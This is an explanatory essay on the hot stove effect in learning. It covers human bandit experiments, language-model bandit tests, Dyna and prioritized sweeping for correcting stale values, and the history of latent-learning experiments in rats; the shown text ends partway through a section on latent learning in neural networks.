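The hot stove effect predicts that people who learn only from their own choices will drift away from variable options. The main rival explanation is that people rely on small samples. They base a choice on a handful of remembered outcomes, and most such samples contain no rare outcomes, so rare outcomes count for too little.

The two explanations predict different choices when the rare outcome is the bad one. In one common problem, one button pays 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2, and the other always pays 3. Someone who remembers only the last three payoffs from the variable button will recall no zeros about half the time, so it will look like a sure 4. Reliance on small samples should therefore lead people to favour the variable button, whereas the hot stove effect should lead them to avoid it after an early zero or two.

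In experiments by Barron and Erev, 48 people made 400 choices each and picked the button with variable payoffs 63% of the time, which seemed to favour small samples as the explanation. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated the test with 42 students in Kyoto, who each made 400 choices in each of three problems. They saw two unmarked buttons and, after each click, only the chosen button's payoff.

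| Option with the higher average | Other option | Choices of the better option, Barron and Erev | Choices of the better option, Fujikawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 for certain | 63% | 48% |
| 4 with probability 0.2 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 51% | 55% |
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 for certain | 28% | 22% |

Fujikawa interpreted the 48% as the two tendencies cancelling out, and concluded that the hot stove effect matters as much as small samples do. The last problem can't distinguish between these explanations, because its rare outcome is the good one and both predict too few choices of the variable button.

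The comparison is suggestive at best. Fujikawa's experiment has no condition that removes the hot stove effect, so the argument depends on a 15-point gap between two groups in different laboratories. Individual students chose the better button anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. If the earlier group varied as much, the gap is only about two standard errors.

In the first problem, seven of the 42 students clicked the better button seven times or fewer in 400 tries. Three of them clicked it exactly once, as a learner that quits after one bad payoff would. Two others never clicked it, so they had no bad experience to react to, and the hot stove effect can't explain their behavior.

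Fujikawa also notes that, across studies, the clearest signs that people neglect rare outcomes come from experiments that show the payoffs of both options after each choice. That design removes the hot stove effect, because people keep seeing the payoffs of an option they avoid. When people see only what they earned, they still strongly neglect rare good outcomes, but there is no clear sign that they neglect rare bad ones. This pattern is expected if the hot stove effect and the neglect of rare outcomes are both real. The two are compatible, since the hot stove effect concerns which outcomes a person sees, while the neglect of rare outcomes concerns how many of those the person uses.

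Outside the laboratory the evidence is more indirect. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, who found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. That fits the theory, but the managers may also have learned a correct lesson about debt. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether they passed up borrowing that would have been profitable. The same summary cites work on trust, where the mechanism is easier to see. Someone who wrongly thinks that others can't be trusted avoids relying on them, and so never finds out that the belief is wrong. Denrell had already applied the idea to first impressions in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). Bad first impressions are more stable than good ones because they reduce contact, but they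 change more easily when people meet often anyway.

### Avoidance through attention

A learner can also miss evidence by ignoring part of what it sees. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* concerns people who learn to attend to only some features of the things they categorize. For example, a forager who got ill after eating two red mushrooms might judge mushrooms by colour alone. If only the red ones with spots are poisonous, the forager avoids the plain red ones too and doesn't look at the spots that would explain the illness. The paper's simulations and experiment linked selective attention to a bias in choices, and its models were also used to design ways of counteracting that bias.

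This is broader than the basic hot stove effect, because a single bad experience lowers the forager's estimate of every option that shares the feature. It resembles how a neural network lowers the values of unvisited states that it represents similarly. The difference is that the forager then avoids those options because of the lowered estimates, so it doesn't get the experience that would correct them.

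### Seeing what the other option would have paid

A forgone payoff is what the learner would have received from an option it did not choose. In an ordinary bandit problem, showing the learner forgone payoffs should remove the hot stove effect, because it can then update the cached value of every option after every choice. In the example with the safe and the risky option, the learner's average for the risky option at 60% odds would settle near 0.2 in the long run, whatever its first few tries brought, and the learner would return to that option.

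Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, found a setting where the same information does harm. Their 78 students made 250 choices between two options. The first always paid 20 points more immediately. The second raised the later payoffs of both options, in proportion to how many times the student had chosen it in the last ten choices. Always choosing the first option earned 30 points per choice, while always choosing the second earned about 80.

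Students who saw only their own payoffs chose the long-term option 49% of the time, compared with 21% for those who also saw the true forgone payoff. In the group with true forgone payoffs, five of 26 students (19%) tried the long-term option once and never went back, while nobody in the other groups did. To check that the extra numbers weren't simply confusing, Otto and Love showed a third group false forgone payoffs that made the long-term option look better in the short term. That group chose it 90% of the time.

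Otto and Love compare the five students who gave up after one try to cats on a stove. The mechanism is somewhat different, though, because these students kept receiving accurate information about the option they avoided. That information covered only the next payoff and left out the option's effect on later rewards. Forgone payoffs correct the hot stove effect when only the next payoff matters. In a task with several steps, the learner also needs to know what the other option would have led to, and can learn that only from a model of the environment or by trying the option.

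### Language models in bandit problems

Researchers now test whether large language models explore sensibly as agents by giving them bandit problems. The model reads a record of past choices and payoffs, then chooses again. Its weights don't change during the test, so the cached values are in effect lines in the prompt, such as how many times an option has been tried and its average payoff so far.

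*When Greedy Wins* (2025) contains the most detailed test of early abandonment. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained two small open models, versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, then ran 64 games of 300 choices each. Each game had five options with noisy payoffs whose averages stayed fixed. The measure of abandonment, called the suffix failure rate, is the share of games in which the model never picks the best option again after a given point. The paper compares the models with a greedy learner, which always takes the option with the best average so far, and UCB, an established algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried less.

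| Learner | Average reward per choice | Choices of the best option | Games without the best option from choice 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| 7-billion model, untrained on bandits | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Same model, trained on the game's payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Same model, trained to match UCB's choices | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |

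Training increased the model's reward but also made it abandon the best option in some games, which the untrained model never did. The untrained model kept returning to good and bad options because it picked the one with the best average only 65% of the time, rather than because it was good at exploring. After training, the model chose the best option almost always in most games and hardly ever in a few. Average reward hides this split because the many good games outweigh the few in which the model is stuck.

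The 9.4% is six games out of 64, compared with none for the untrained model and three for UCB, so the difference from UCB could easily be chance.

The mechanism that Chen and colleagues found in the model's written reasoning is a better reason to take the finding seriously. UCB scores an option by its average plus a bonus, $C\sqrt{\log t / N}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has tried the option, $t$ is the number of choices so far and $C$ is a constant. As $t$ grows, the bonus of a neglected option grows until UCB tries it again. In 98% of its explanations, the model trained to match UCB used $\log(N+1)$ in place of $\log t$, so its bonus doesn't depend on the total number of choices. With $C = 0.5$ and an option tried five times, UCB's bonus rises from 0.44 at the 50th choice to 0.53 at the 300th, whereas the model's bonus stays at 0.30 for as long as it avoids the option. The option's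 score therefore stays fixed, like a cached value in a table, even if the option improves.

Other tests give similar but less detailed evidence. *TextBandit* (2025) gave four small models bandit problems in plain language and removed their step-by-step reasoning to get clear answers. Models that happened to pick a mediocre option first tended to keep choosing it. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B, 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.4% for Phi-2. These shares don't separate models that tried the best option and gave it up from models that never gave it a fair trial, so the suffix failure rate is more useful. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models explore more without further training, also reports suffix failures, counting the runs in which a model never picks the best option in the second half.

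The models in the first two tests have at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. Chen and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed, so the failures they saw come from bad luck and premature confidence. Nobody raised the payoff of an option after the model had dropped it, which would have directly tested whether a language model acts on a stale value.

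## Carrying a change to unvisited states by planning and replay

When the payoff at the left end drops from 4 to 1, a model-based agent can make the final move once, replace the 4 in its model with a 1, and then recompute the values of the whole arm without walking it again. This takes computation and relies on the rest of the model still being accurate.

### Dyna

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, introduced a design called Dyna, which mixes trial and error with planning. The version built on Q-learning, Dyna-Q, keeps the usual table of action values and adds a second table, the model, with an entry for each action the agent has tried in each state. It repeats four steps:

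1. The agent takes an action and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates the cached value of that action with the ordinary Q-learning rule.
3. It writes the reward and the next state into the model, replacing the old entry.
4. It picks a state and an action from the model at random, looks up the stored result, and applies the same Q-learning rule as if it had just made that move. It does this $k$ times before its next real action.

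The agent still chooses actions by looking up cached values, so it chooses as quickly as a model-free agent. Planning runs in the background and keeps those values up to date.

In the two-arm example, suppose the agent has just collected the reward of 1 at the left end and recorded it in its model. Every outcome in the model is certain, so the simulated updates can use a step size of 1. If the agent updates the last room first, that room's value becomes 1. Updating the third room, the second room, the first room and the left door in turn then gives each of them the same value. Five simulated updates in this order correct the whole arm, and the agent goes right on the next run. The model-free agent with a step size of 0.1 needed 56 walks.

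Dyna-Q picks its simulated moves at random, however, and most picks are useless. Only one of the ten state-action pairs, five in each arm, can pass the correction on at any moment. An update of the first room, for instance, changes nothing while the second room still has a value of 4. Each useful pick takes ten tries on average, and the agent needs five of them in order, so the full correction takes 50 updates on average. With $k = 10$, the agent makes only ten updates between collecting the 1 and choosing a door again, so it almost certainly goes left a second time. By the run after that, it has made 60 updates, and it goes right about three times in four.

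A small step size slows planning too. If the simulated updates use a step size of 0.1, the left door's value falls below 2 after 52 backward passes through the arm, or 260 updates. If the updates are picked at random instead, its average value falls below 2 after 566 updates, which is only about 11 runs at 50 simulated updates per run.

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* shows the effect of planning in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. The agents were learning the maze for the first time, so they had no old values to correct. Halfway through its second trip, an agent without planning had learned only the last step of the route, because each trip added one step. An agent with 100 simulated updates per move had by then worked out much of the route, and it generally found and followed the best path by its fourth trip.

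### Replay instead of a model

Replay does much the same thing without a separate model, because the agent keeps applying the update rule to the moves in its replay buffer. A stored move from the first room to the second contains a reward of 0 and the name of the second room, but no cached value. Each time the agent replays the move, the update uses the second room's current cached value, so a correction can spread through rooms the agent hasn't entered since the change. Experiments suggest that people do something similar while resting.

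Replay can also spread outdated values, because the buffer still contains the old payoffs. One payoff of 1 among a hundred old 4s barely lowers the average, so replay will spread a value of almost 4 through the arm. A model that averages all past observations has the same weakness. Dyna-Q's table avoids this by overwriting the old entry, but it then depends on a single observation, which works in the two-arm example only because nothing there is random.

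### Updating the most affected states first

Updating randomly chosen states wastes more effort as the environment grows. Prioritized sweeping starts from the state where something surprising happened and works backwards. In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moore and Atkeson give each state a list of its predecessors, the states from which the agent has moved directly into it. When a state's value changes, the agent works out how much each predecessor's value could change as a result and puts the predecessors in a queue, with the largest possible change first. It then updates the state at the front of the queue and repeats until the queue is empty or the agent has used up its computation for that move.

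In the left arm, the new payoff puts the last room in the queue with a priority of 3, the size of the error. Updating that room adds the third room, also with a priority of 3, and so on back to the left door. Nothing leads into the start room, so the queue is empty after five updates, and no rooms from the right arm are ever added.

Too few simulated updates per move can still delay the correction. With three, the agent corrects the values of the last, third and second rooms, but the left door's value is still 4 when it has to choose a door. It goes left, finishes the correction during its next move, and has to walk to the end of the one-way arm before it can go right.

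Moore and Atkeson compared prioritized sweeping with a version of Dyna that also favours unexplored actions, allowing each to process ten states per real move. In a maze of 4,528 states, prioritized sweeping needed 59,000 moves before 98% of its decisions were optimal, and Dyna needed 245,000. The advantage was smaller when half of the moves went in random directions (200,000 moves for prioritized sweeping and 310,000 for Dyna), and in a maze of 117 states prioritized sweeping was slightly slower.

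In another task, agents had to steer a rod through a maze. When Moore and Atkeson raised the number of updates per move from 100 to 2,000, the number of moves Dyna needed fell from 55,000 to 21,000, but the number prioritized sweeping needed fell only from 14,000 to 13,500. With 100 updates, prioritized sweeping was already learning nearly everything it could from its observations. All of these agents were learning a fixed environment from scratch, so the results measure how efficiently each method spreads new information, and only indirectly how well it replaces old information.

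*Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests prioritized sweeping on rewards that shift repeatedly. With a fixed budget, the ordinary version updated only states near the changed reward. A variant that also orders its updates by the overall structure of the environment reduced the error faster at every size and budget tested, with most of the gain just after each shift. When both versions ran inside Dyna for the same length of time, they performed nearly the same, because both had time to finish correcting their values. The order of updates therefore matters most when the agent must act before it has finished planning.

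### Searching at the moment of choice

An agent can also wait until it has to choose, then use its model to look ahead from its current state. In the start room, it follows the left arm through the model for five moves and finds a reward of 1, follows the right arm and finds a reward of 2, and goes right. The search uses no cached values, so stale ones don't affect the choice, even if every value in the left arm is still 4. The agent usually discards the results after choosing and searches again at the next choice.

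Searching ahead takes a lot of computation when there are many options. With two actions in every state, looking ten moves ahead means comparing 1,024 sequences. Agents therefore usually stop the search early and use a cached value for the state where it stopped, so stale values can still affect their choices. If the agent has visited the left end once since the drop, with a step size of 0.1, the last room's cached value is 3.7. A search four moves deep ends in that room, so the agent compares 3.7 with 2 and goes left. A search one move deeper reaches the current payoff of 1.

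*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a short search because Dyna-Q adapts poorly when a move that was unsafe early in a run becomes safe later. At every step, the agent plans a limited number of moves ahead and takes only the first, leaving its long-term values unchanged. If the search is too short, the agent can go in circles and never finish the task. Searching further ahead helps, and the agent also occasionally acts at random to escape loops.

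### When the model is out of date

Planning can only spread what is in the model, including any errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that one incorrect stored move can make an agent reinforce a wrong value many times. For example, suppose a faulty sensor reports a payoff of 1 at the left end when the true payoff is still 4. A model-free agent with a step size of 0.1 lowers one value to 3.7 and keeps going left, so it soon corrects the mistake. A planning agent that overwrites its model lowers every value along the left arm to 1 and goes right. It then has no reason to return, so a single bad reading causes the hot stove effect again.

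The model can also be out of date in places the agent has stopped visiting. Sutton tested this in two changing mazes with three agents: Dyna-Q; Dyna-Q+, which adds an exploration bonus to Dyna-Q; and Dyna-AHC, an older design that stores its policy separately from its values. Each agent made ten simulated updates per real move.

In the blocking maze, a short path was open for the first 1,000 moves. Sutton then closed it, opened a longer one, and ran the agents for another 2,000 moves, averaging the results over 50 runs. Both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 moves, while Dyna-AHC earned almost no reward after the change. The agents' outdated models led them straight to the barrier but did not include the new opening, which they still had to find.

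In the shortcut maze, the agents had 3,000 moves to learn a long path, and then a shorter one opened while the long path stayed available. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Dyna-Q's model still had a barrier there, so more planning only confirmed the long path as the best route. This is the same problem of avoided options, in an environment with many steps.

### A bonus for long-untried actions

Dyna-Q+ records how many moves have passed since the agent last tried each action in each state. Call this number $\tau$ (tau). Its updates add a bonus to the reward that grows with $\tau$:

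$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The constant $\kappa$ (kappa) sets the size of the bonus, which is used because an action's result is more likely to have changed the longer the action has gone untried. Dyna-Q+ can also simulate actions it has never tried, so they get a bonus too. In its model, these actions give no reward and leave the agent in the same state.

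Planning adds up the bonuses along a route. Suppose the reward at the right end has risen from 2 to 10 while the agent keeps going left for 4, and let $\kappa$ be 0.01. If the agent has not tried any of the five moves in the right arm for $\tau$ moves, planning raises the right door's value to about $2 + 5 \times 0.01\sqrt{\tau}$. Ignoring the tiny bonuses in the left arm, this value reaches 4 when $\tau$ is about 1,600, or after some 320 runs. The agent then goes right and finds the 10. If only the door's own bonus counted, the switch would take 25 times as long, about 8,000 runs.

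If the right end still pays 2, the agent has lost 2 points by checking, and it will check again in another 320 runs or so. Doubling $\kappa$ cuts the wait to about a quarter but makes the checks about four times as frequent. Sutton saw this kind of loss in the shortcut maze, where Dyna-Q+ learned the long path faster than the other agents but earned reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened. In an environment that never changes, Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q. He suggested letting the agent learn how large the bonus should be from how often its environment changes. The mazes were also small enough for the agents to explore completely, and retrying every action would take far longer in a large environment.

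### Values that lag behind the model

An agent can have a correct model and still act on stale values if it doesn't update them by planning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* isolated this problem in a small grid. Two agents learned the same kind of model and made one planning update per move, one to a state chosen at random from the whole grid and the other to its current state. They learned the original task about equally well. Both then went through the test by van Seijen and colleagues, in which they trained only near the terminal state whose reward had dropped.

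The agent with random updates switched to the better end everywhere. The other agent's model also contained the new payoff, but its values outside the training area never changed, and it mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. It did worse than a model-free agent, which kept heading for the changed end and collected the reward of 1 there. Recomputing only some of the values can therefore be worse than recomputing none.

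Stale values can also damage the model. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that train their model to predict next states with the right value, even if other details are wrong. This training requires a value function, and the agents usually update the model many times before they update the values again. After the first few updates, the agent is training the model against values that describe an older version of it. The environment never changed in these experiments.

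The remedy was to refit the value function during model training, which needs no new real experience. One algorithm did this every 20 model updates and another every 5. In tests with one of them, refitting improved performance on every simulated control task except two easy ones. With the other, training the model on values roughly matched ordinary model training on several tasks and did badly on two of the walking robots, so refitting doesn't make this kind of model reliable everywhere.

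### Planning with shared weights

When states share weights, the agent also has to choose which inputs to plan from. An early method called linear Dyna ran its simulated updates on artificial inputs with a single feature switched on, although real states have several. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity* found that this version failed to adapt to a changed payoff. When the agent instead planned from stored feature vectors of states it had visited, it adapted quickly and earned nearly the best possible reward. Planning from visited states worked less well with neural networks, whose models had trouble with outdated or forgotten data.

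Spreading planning updates evenly over all states can also make the values grow without limit if the states share weights, whereas in a table a badly chosen update is merely wasted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains a classic example by Baird, in which five states each lead to a sixth, the sixth leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so the true values are all 0. The estimated values all depend partly on one shared weight. Suppose the sixth state has a value of 10, the others have a value of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Each of the five states then has a TD error of $+8.9$, and the sixth has an error of only $-0.1$. If the agent updates all six equally often, the shared weight rises, which raises the sixth state's value further, and the process repeats. If the agent instead updated states as often as it visited them, it would spend nearly all its updates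 on the sixth, and its values would settle.

An agent commonly computes the value of the next state from an older copy of its network, which it updates only slowly. This makes learning steadier, but the copy's values are out of date. If the agent refreshes the copy at intervals and uses one-step updates, a correction can travel back only one move per refresh, apart from what spreads through shared weights. In the left arm, the new payoff would need four refreshes to reach the door, however many simulated updates the agent makes in between.

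## Latent learning in rats

A planning agent can use a new payoff everywhere at once only because it has already stored what leads to what, including facts that were useless when it learned them. From the late 1920s to the 1950s, psychologists argued over whether rats also store such facts. Latent learning is learning that doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. In the usual experiment, a rat runs through a maze without finding any food. The experimenter then puts food at the end and watches how quickly the rat stops making wrong turns.

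### Reward as a stamp

The theory under attack went back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect. *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) traces its development. According to the law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected to that situation ("stamped in"), and those closely followed by discomfort become less so. Thorndike at first had a second law, that repetition alone strengthens a connection, but he later gave it a very minor role, so his theory came to explain learning almost entirely by reward.

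Clark Hull, a later stimulus-response theorist, developed the law of effect into a system of quantities such as habit strength (how firmly a situation is tied to a response), drive (such as hunger) and incentive. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, he aimed to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial.

An animal of this kind, now called a model-free agent, stores how strongly each place prompts a left or right turn, but not where the turn leads. If these connections form only through reward, a hungry rat should learn nothing from running a maze ten times without food.

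Critics of the law also asked how a reward could act on a response that was already over. Thorndike answered that the response leaves a trace in the nervous system that is still there when the reward arrives. Hull likewise proposed that the effect of a stimulus persists briefly after the stimulus ends. Eligibility traces serve the same purpose in a reinforcement learning program.

### Food on the eleventh day

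Hugh Blodgett ran the first of these experiments at Berkeley in 1929 and gave latent learning its name. His maze had six choice points, with doors that closed behind the rats to stop them from going back. Each hungry rat made one run a day. One group found food at the end from the start. Two other groups ate only in their home cages until the third or the seventh day, when they first found food in the maze. Their errors fell only a little while the maze had no food, then fell sharply just after the first meal there.

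Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, also at Berkeley, repeated the test in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 T-shaped choice points, again with one run a day. One group of hungry rats always found food at the end, a second group never did, and a late-fed group first found it on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the late-fed rats did as well on day 12 as the always-fed rats, although they had eaten in the maze only once and the always-fed rats had eaten there eleven times. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, adds that the late-fed rats later made even fewer wrong turns than the always-fed rats. Tolman concluded that reward affects what an animal does with its knowledge more than whether it acquires any.

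### The same maze for an agent with cached values

Suppose an agent with cached values runs a maze like this, and every value starts at 0. At each choice point, the agent takes the turn with the higher value, or picks at random if the two are equal. If it enters a blind alley, it comes back and takes the other turn. Before it has learned anything, the agent averages half an error per choice point, or 7 per run.

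Without food, all rewards and next-state values are 0, so every TD error is 0 and no values change. After ten unrewarded runs, the agent still makes 7 errors. On day 11 it finds food, and one-step TD raises only the value of the last correct turn. The correction then moves back one choice point per run, as in the two-arm example.

| Day | Expected errors, food from day 1 | Expected errors, food from day 11 |
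|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 22 | 0 | 1.5 |

This favors the agent, because the agent acts on the smallest difference in value and never explores once it has one. Even so, the late-fed agent is five errors behind on day 12, by which time the real late-fed rats had caught up.

A planning agent can reproduce this result. During the ten unrewarded runs, it learns which turns lead onwards and which lead to dead ends. After a single meal it also knows where the food is, so it can work out the correct turn at every choice point before the next run.

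### Can traces or habituation explain it?

A sudden improvement on day 12 does not by itself require a map, because eligibility traces seem able to produce it too. With traces, one rewarded run raises the values of all the turns the agent made on the way. At each choice point, the correct turn gets more credit than the blind alley because the agent took it more recently, so the agent could run the maze without errors the next day.

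But eligibility traces would produce the same sudden improvement on day 2 in the always-fed group, and those rats improved gradually over many days. On the morning of day 11, the late-fed agent's table is all zeros, just like that of an agent that has never seen the maze, so no choice of step size, trace length or exploration rate can make the two agents respond differently to their first meal. The account can work only if the ten unrewarded days change the agent in some way.

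Habituation could be the missing factor. A rat in a strange place may enter blind alleys out of curiosity or fear, even if it has already learned the way to the food. The always-fed rats would then improve slowly because they had to get used to the maze, while the late-fed rats were already used to it when the food appeared. Together with traces, this reproduces the pattern, including the many errors of the never-fed group, which had no reason to hurry to the end. But the rats would have to learn the whole maze from one run. If a trace fades by a tenth at each choice point, the first turn gets only a quarter of the credit that the last one gets, even on a run without errors, and Hull's own trace lasted only a short time.

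Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale, two psychologists in the stimulus-response tradition, made a more specific proposal. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, calls it the most satisfactory stimulus-response explanation. They suggested that during unrewarded runs, the habit of taking the correct path becomes slightly stronger than the habit of entering a blind alley. When the rat finds food, the maze itself begins to arouse a hunger-related drive. Drive multiplies habit strength, so the small existing difference suddenly becomes a large one.

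For example, suppose that after ten unrewarded runs a rat favours the correct turn by odds of 3 to 2, so it makes 5.6 errors on average over the 14 choice points. Under a common rule for turning strengths into choices, multiplying the difference in strength between the correct and incorrect turns by five raises the odds to their fifth power, about 7.6 to 1. Errors would drop to 1.6 overnight, even though the rat had not learned where any turn leads.

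This requires a slight preference for the correct path before any food appears. Ormrod notes that the unrewarded groups improved somewhat, so they had such a preference. A learner with cached values could have acquired it from a small reward at the end of each daily run, if a hungry rat finds it rewarding to be taken out of the maze and to eat at home later. The multiplier is still essential, because one-step TD would pass the larger reward back only one choice point per run.

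### Blind alleys

Blodgett used "latent learning" to mean learning that did not appear in performance, but later work cast doubt on whether his rats fit that description. Jensen reports that when Reynolds repeated the experiment, the learning did show before the reward. Rats learned to avoid the blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes.

Jensen also explains why Blodgett's design has no good control group. Rats fed from the first day differ from late-fed rats in drive and handling as well as in reward. Control rats kept in a simple box for the same time miss the experience of moving through a maze, and control rats run in a different maze might learn habits that interfere in the real one. He prefers a design by Buxton and Haney, in which rats explore a maze freely before food appears and the controls spend the same time in another enclosure.

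Jensen tested a theory that explains the result without reward or a map. According to this theory, a rat briefly shut in a blind alley gets tired of its cues and starts to avoid the alley. It also holds that the layout forces the rat to spend more time on the correct path, which strengthens its responses there. Jensen built mazes out of hexagons with movable blocks, so that he could add or remove blind alleys, and ran 77 rats in three experiments.

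In the ordinary maze with blind alleys, rats that had explored for six hours over two days performed better in 16 test runs with food than rats that had not explored, and the difference was significant at the 1% level. Exploration did not help when the exploring rats could walk only the correct path, or when all the blocks were removed, leaving no blind alleys and no single correct path.

A rat with a good map should have gained something from exploring in all three cases, so the results count against a simple map theory. But the single-path experiment had only 21 rats, about ten per group, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there was none. Jensen also calls its design unclear. The experiment without blocks had more rats and is stronger evidence. A few days before exploring, all the rats had found food in a similar small maze on two days out of four, so even the positive result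 does not show learning in animals with no reason to expect food.

By then the literature was large and confusing. Donald Thistlethwaite's 1951 review listed 76 references, and Jensen counted at least thirty more studies over the next six years. Thistlethwaite sorted the experiments by what the rat found in the maze. In designs like Blodgett's and like Buxton and Haney's, where food appeared only after the rat knew the maze, most studies found that familiarity reduced errors. In the others, food or water was there from the start, but the rat didn't want it, either because it was full or because it was hungry and the maze contained only water. The experimenter later made the rat want the food or water and watched whether it went to the right place.

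These last designs are much better at distinguishing a map from a habit strengthened by drive, because drive can strengthen only the habits a rat already has, whereas a rat with a map can go to a place it previously had no reason to prefer. Philip Jensen describes the results of these studies as highly contradictory, but accounts written for other purposes often treat the outcome as settled. For example, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) write in *Latent learning* that rats which had ignored food and water in a maze would rush to the right locations once they were hungry or thirsty. The next generation of experiments gave cleaner results by changing the value of a food the animal already worked for.

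### A blocked path and a shortcut

Tolman and Honzik published another experiment in 1930 that is harder to explain with cached values. A short, a middle and a long path led from a fork to the food, and the short and middle paths shared their last section. After the rats had learned to prefer the shorter paths, the experimenters blocked the shared section. The rats ran down the short path, met the barrier and went back to the fork. Most of them then chose the long path without trying the middle one.

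Suppose the food is worth 1 and lies four, six and ten moves from the fork, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The cached values of the three paths at the fork are then about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.39. Meeting the barrier lowers the value of the short path, but even with eligibility traces, the update reaches only the path the agent has just run. The middle path keeps its stale value of 0.59, so the agent tries it next and runs into the same barrier from the other side. It takes the long path only after that. A stronger drive would not help, because multiplying all three values by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. To skip the middle path, the rat has to know that this path passes through the blocked section.

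This knowledge could be less than a full map. A rat that stored only how often each path led it through each place, as in the successor representation, would also give up the middle path if it treated the barrier as unpleasant, because the unpleasantness would count against every path that used to pass there. The first choice after the barrier is therefore clearer evidence against a plain value cache than for any particular alternative. Such research was common at the time. Dewsbury (2000), in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*, found a rich literature from that decade on insight, reasoning and spatial problems in animals, contrary to the usual story that behaviourists had driven such topics out.

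Tolman's best-known evidence for maps came later, in a 1946 experiment with Ritchie and Kalish. Rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys that fanned out. If the rats had learned only to run down a particular alley, they should have picked an alley next to it. Ormrod reports that few did, and that by far the most common choice was an alley that pointed towards where the food had been.

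Kim reports in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to reproduce the shortcut result, that few psychologists know this, and that the rats' behaviour may have a better explanation than a map. The detour result doesn't depend on the shortcut result, because a detour requires only knowing which familiar paths share a section, whereas a shortcut requires a sense of direction and distance across ground the rat has never covered.

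### What Tolman meant by a map

In 1948 Tolman summed up the Berkeley work in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. His opponents pictured the brain as a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing responses. Tolman compared it to a control room that works the signals into a tentative map of the environment. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* traces the modern distinction between goal-directed action and habit to this dispute. That distinction corresponds roughly to the one between model-based and model-free agents.

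It is less clear whether Tolman believed in maps inside the head. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that he used the map as a metaphor, and sometimes as a diagram, for the causes of behaviour that only psychology could describe. On this reading, Tolman was continuing an old argument among behaviourists about how much psychology should borrow from physiology. Delmore points out that Tolman hardly mentioned maps in the last twelve years of his career and kept calling his theoretical terms mere aids to thinking. MacCorquodale and Meehl complained in 1954 that the maps were metaphors that covered gaps in the theory, although they granted that the experiments were a problem for stimulus-response theorists.

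Delmore's argument is about what Tolman meant, and it doesn't change how the rats behaved. A rat that avoids the middle path uses knowledge about what leads where, whatever Tolman would have called it. But the argument is a good reason not to cite Tolman's 1948 paper as proof that rats carry a detailed internal map, since he gave few details of what such a map would contain.

### The textbook version

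Introductory psychology courses, where most people first learn about latent learning, give a much simpler account. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed how 48 textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 covered the topic. He objects to the claims that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that the cognitive map is therefore the only explanation left. He also argues that textbooks tend to wrongly present B. F. Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought reinforcement was necessary for learning.

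Much of this criticism is justified. Meehl and MacCorquodale's explanation accounts for the sudden drop in errors, and the slight improvement of the unfed rats fits it well. It is also hard to guarantee "no reward" when an animal eats after leaving the maze. But there is still strong evidence against the simplest view, that an unrewarded run has no lasting effect on the rat. Every serious explanation of the day-12 result, including behaviourist ones, has to accept that the rats retained something from the first ten days.

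Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*, a current online course, still credits Tolman with discovering latent learning, although Blodgett published on it the year before Tolman and Honzik did.

### Latent learning in neural networks

Lampinen and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, studied latent learning in neural networks. They define it as picking up information that doesn't matter for the present task but might for a later one. They tested small language models trained from scratch and agents that navigate grid mazes.

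In one test, a language model learned many codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. Some entries appeared only in a codebook's written definition, and no training example used them to encode a message. After training, the model could recite the definition when given the codebook's name, and it could encode with the unused entries when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, its accuracy on those entries was close to zero.

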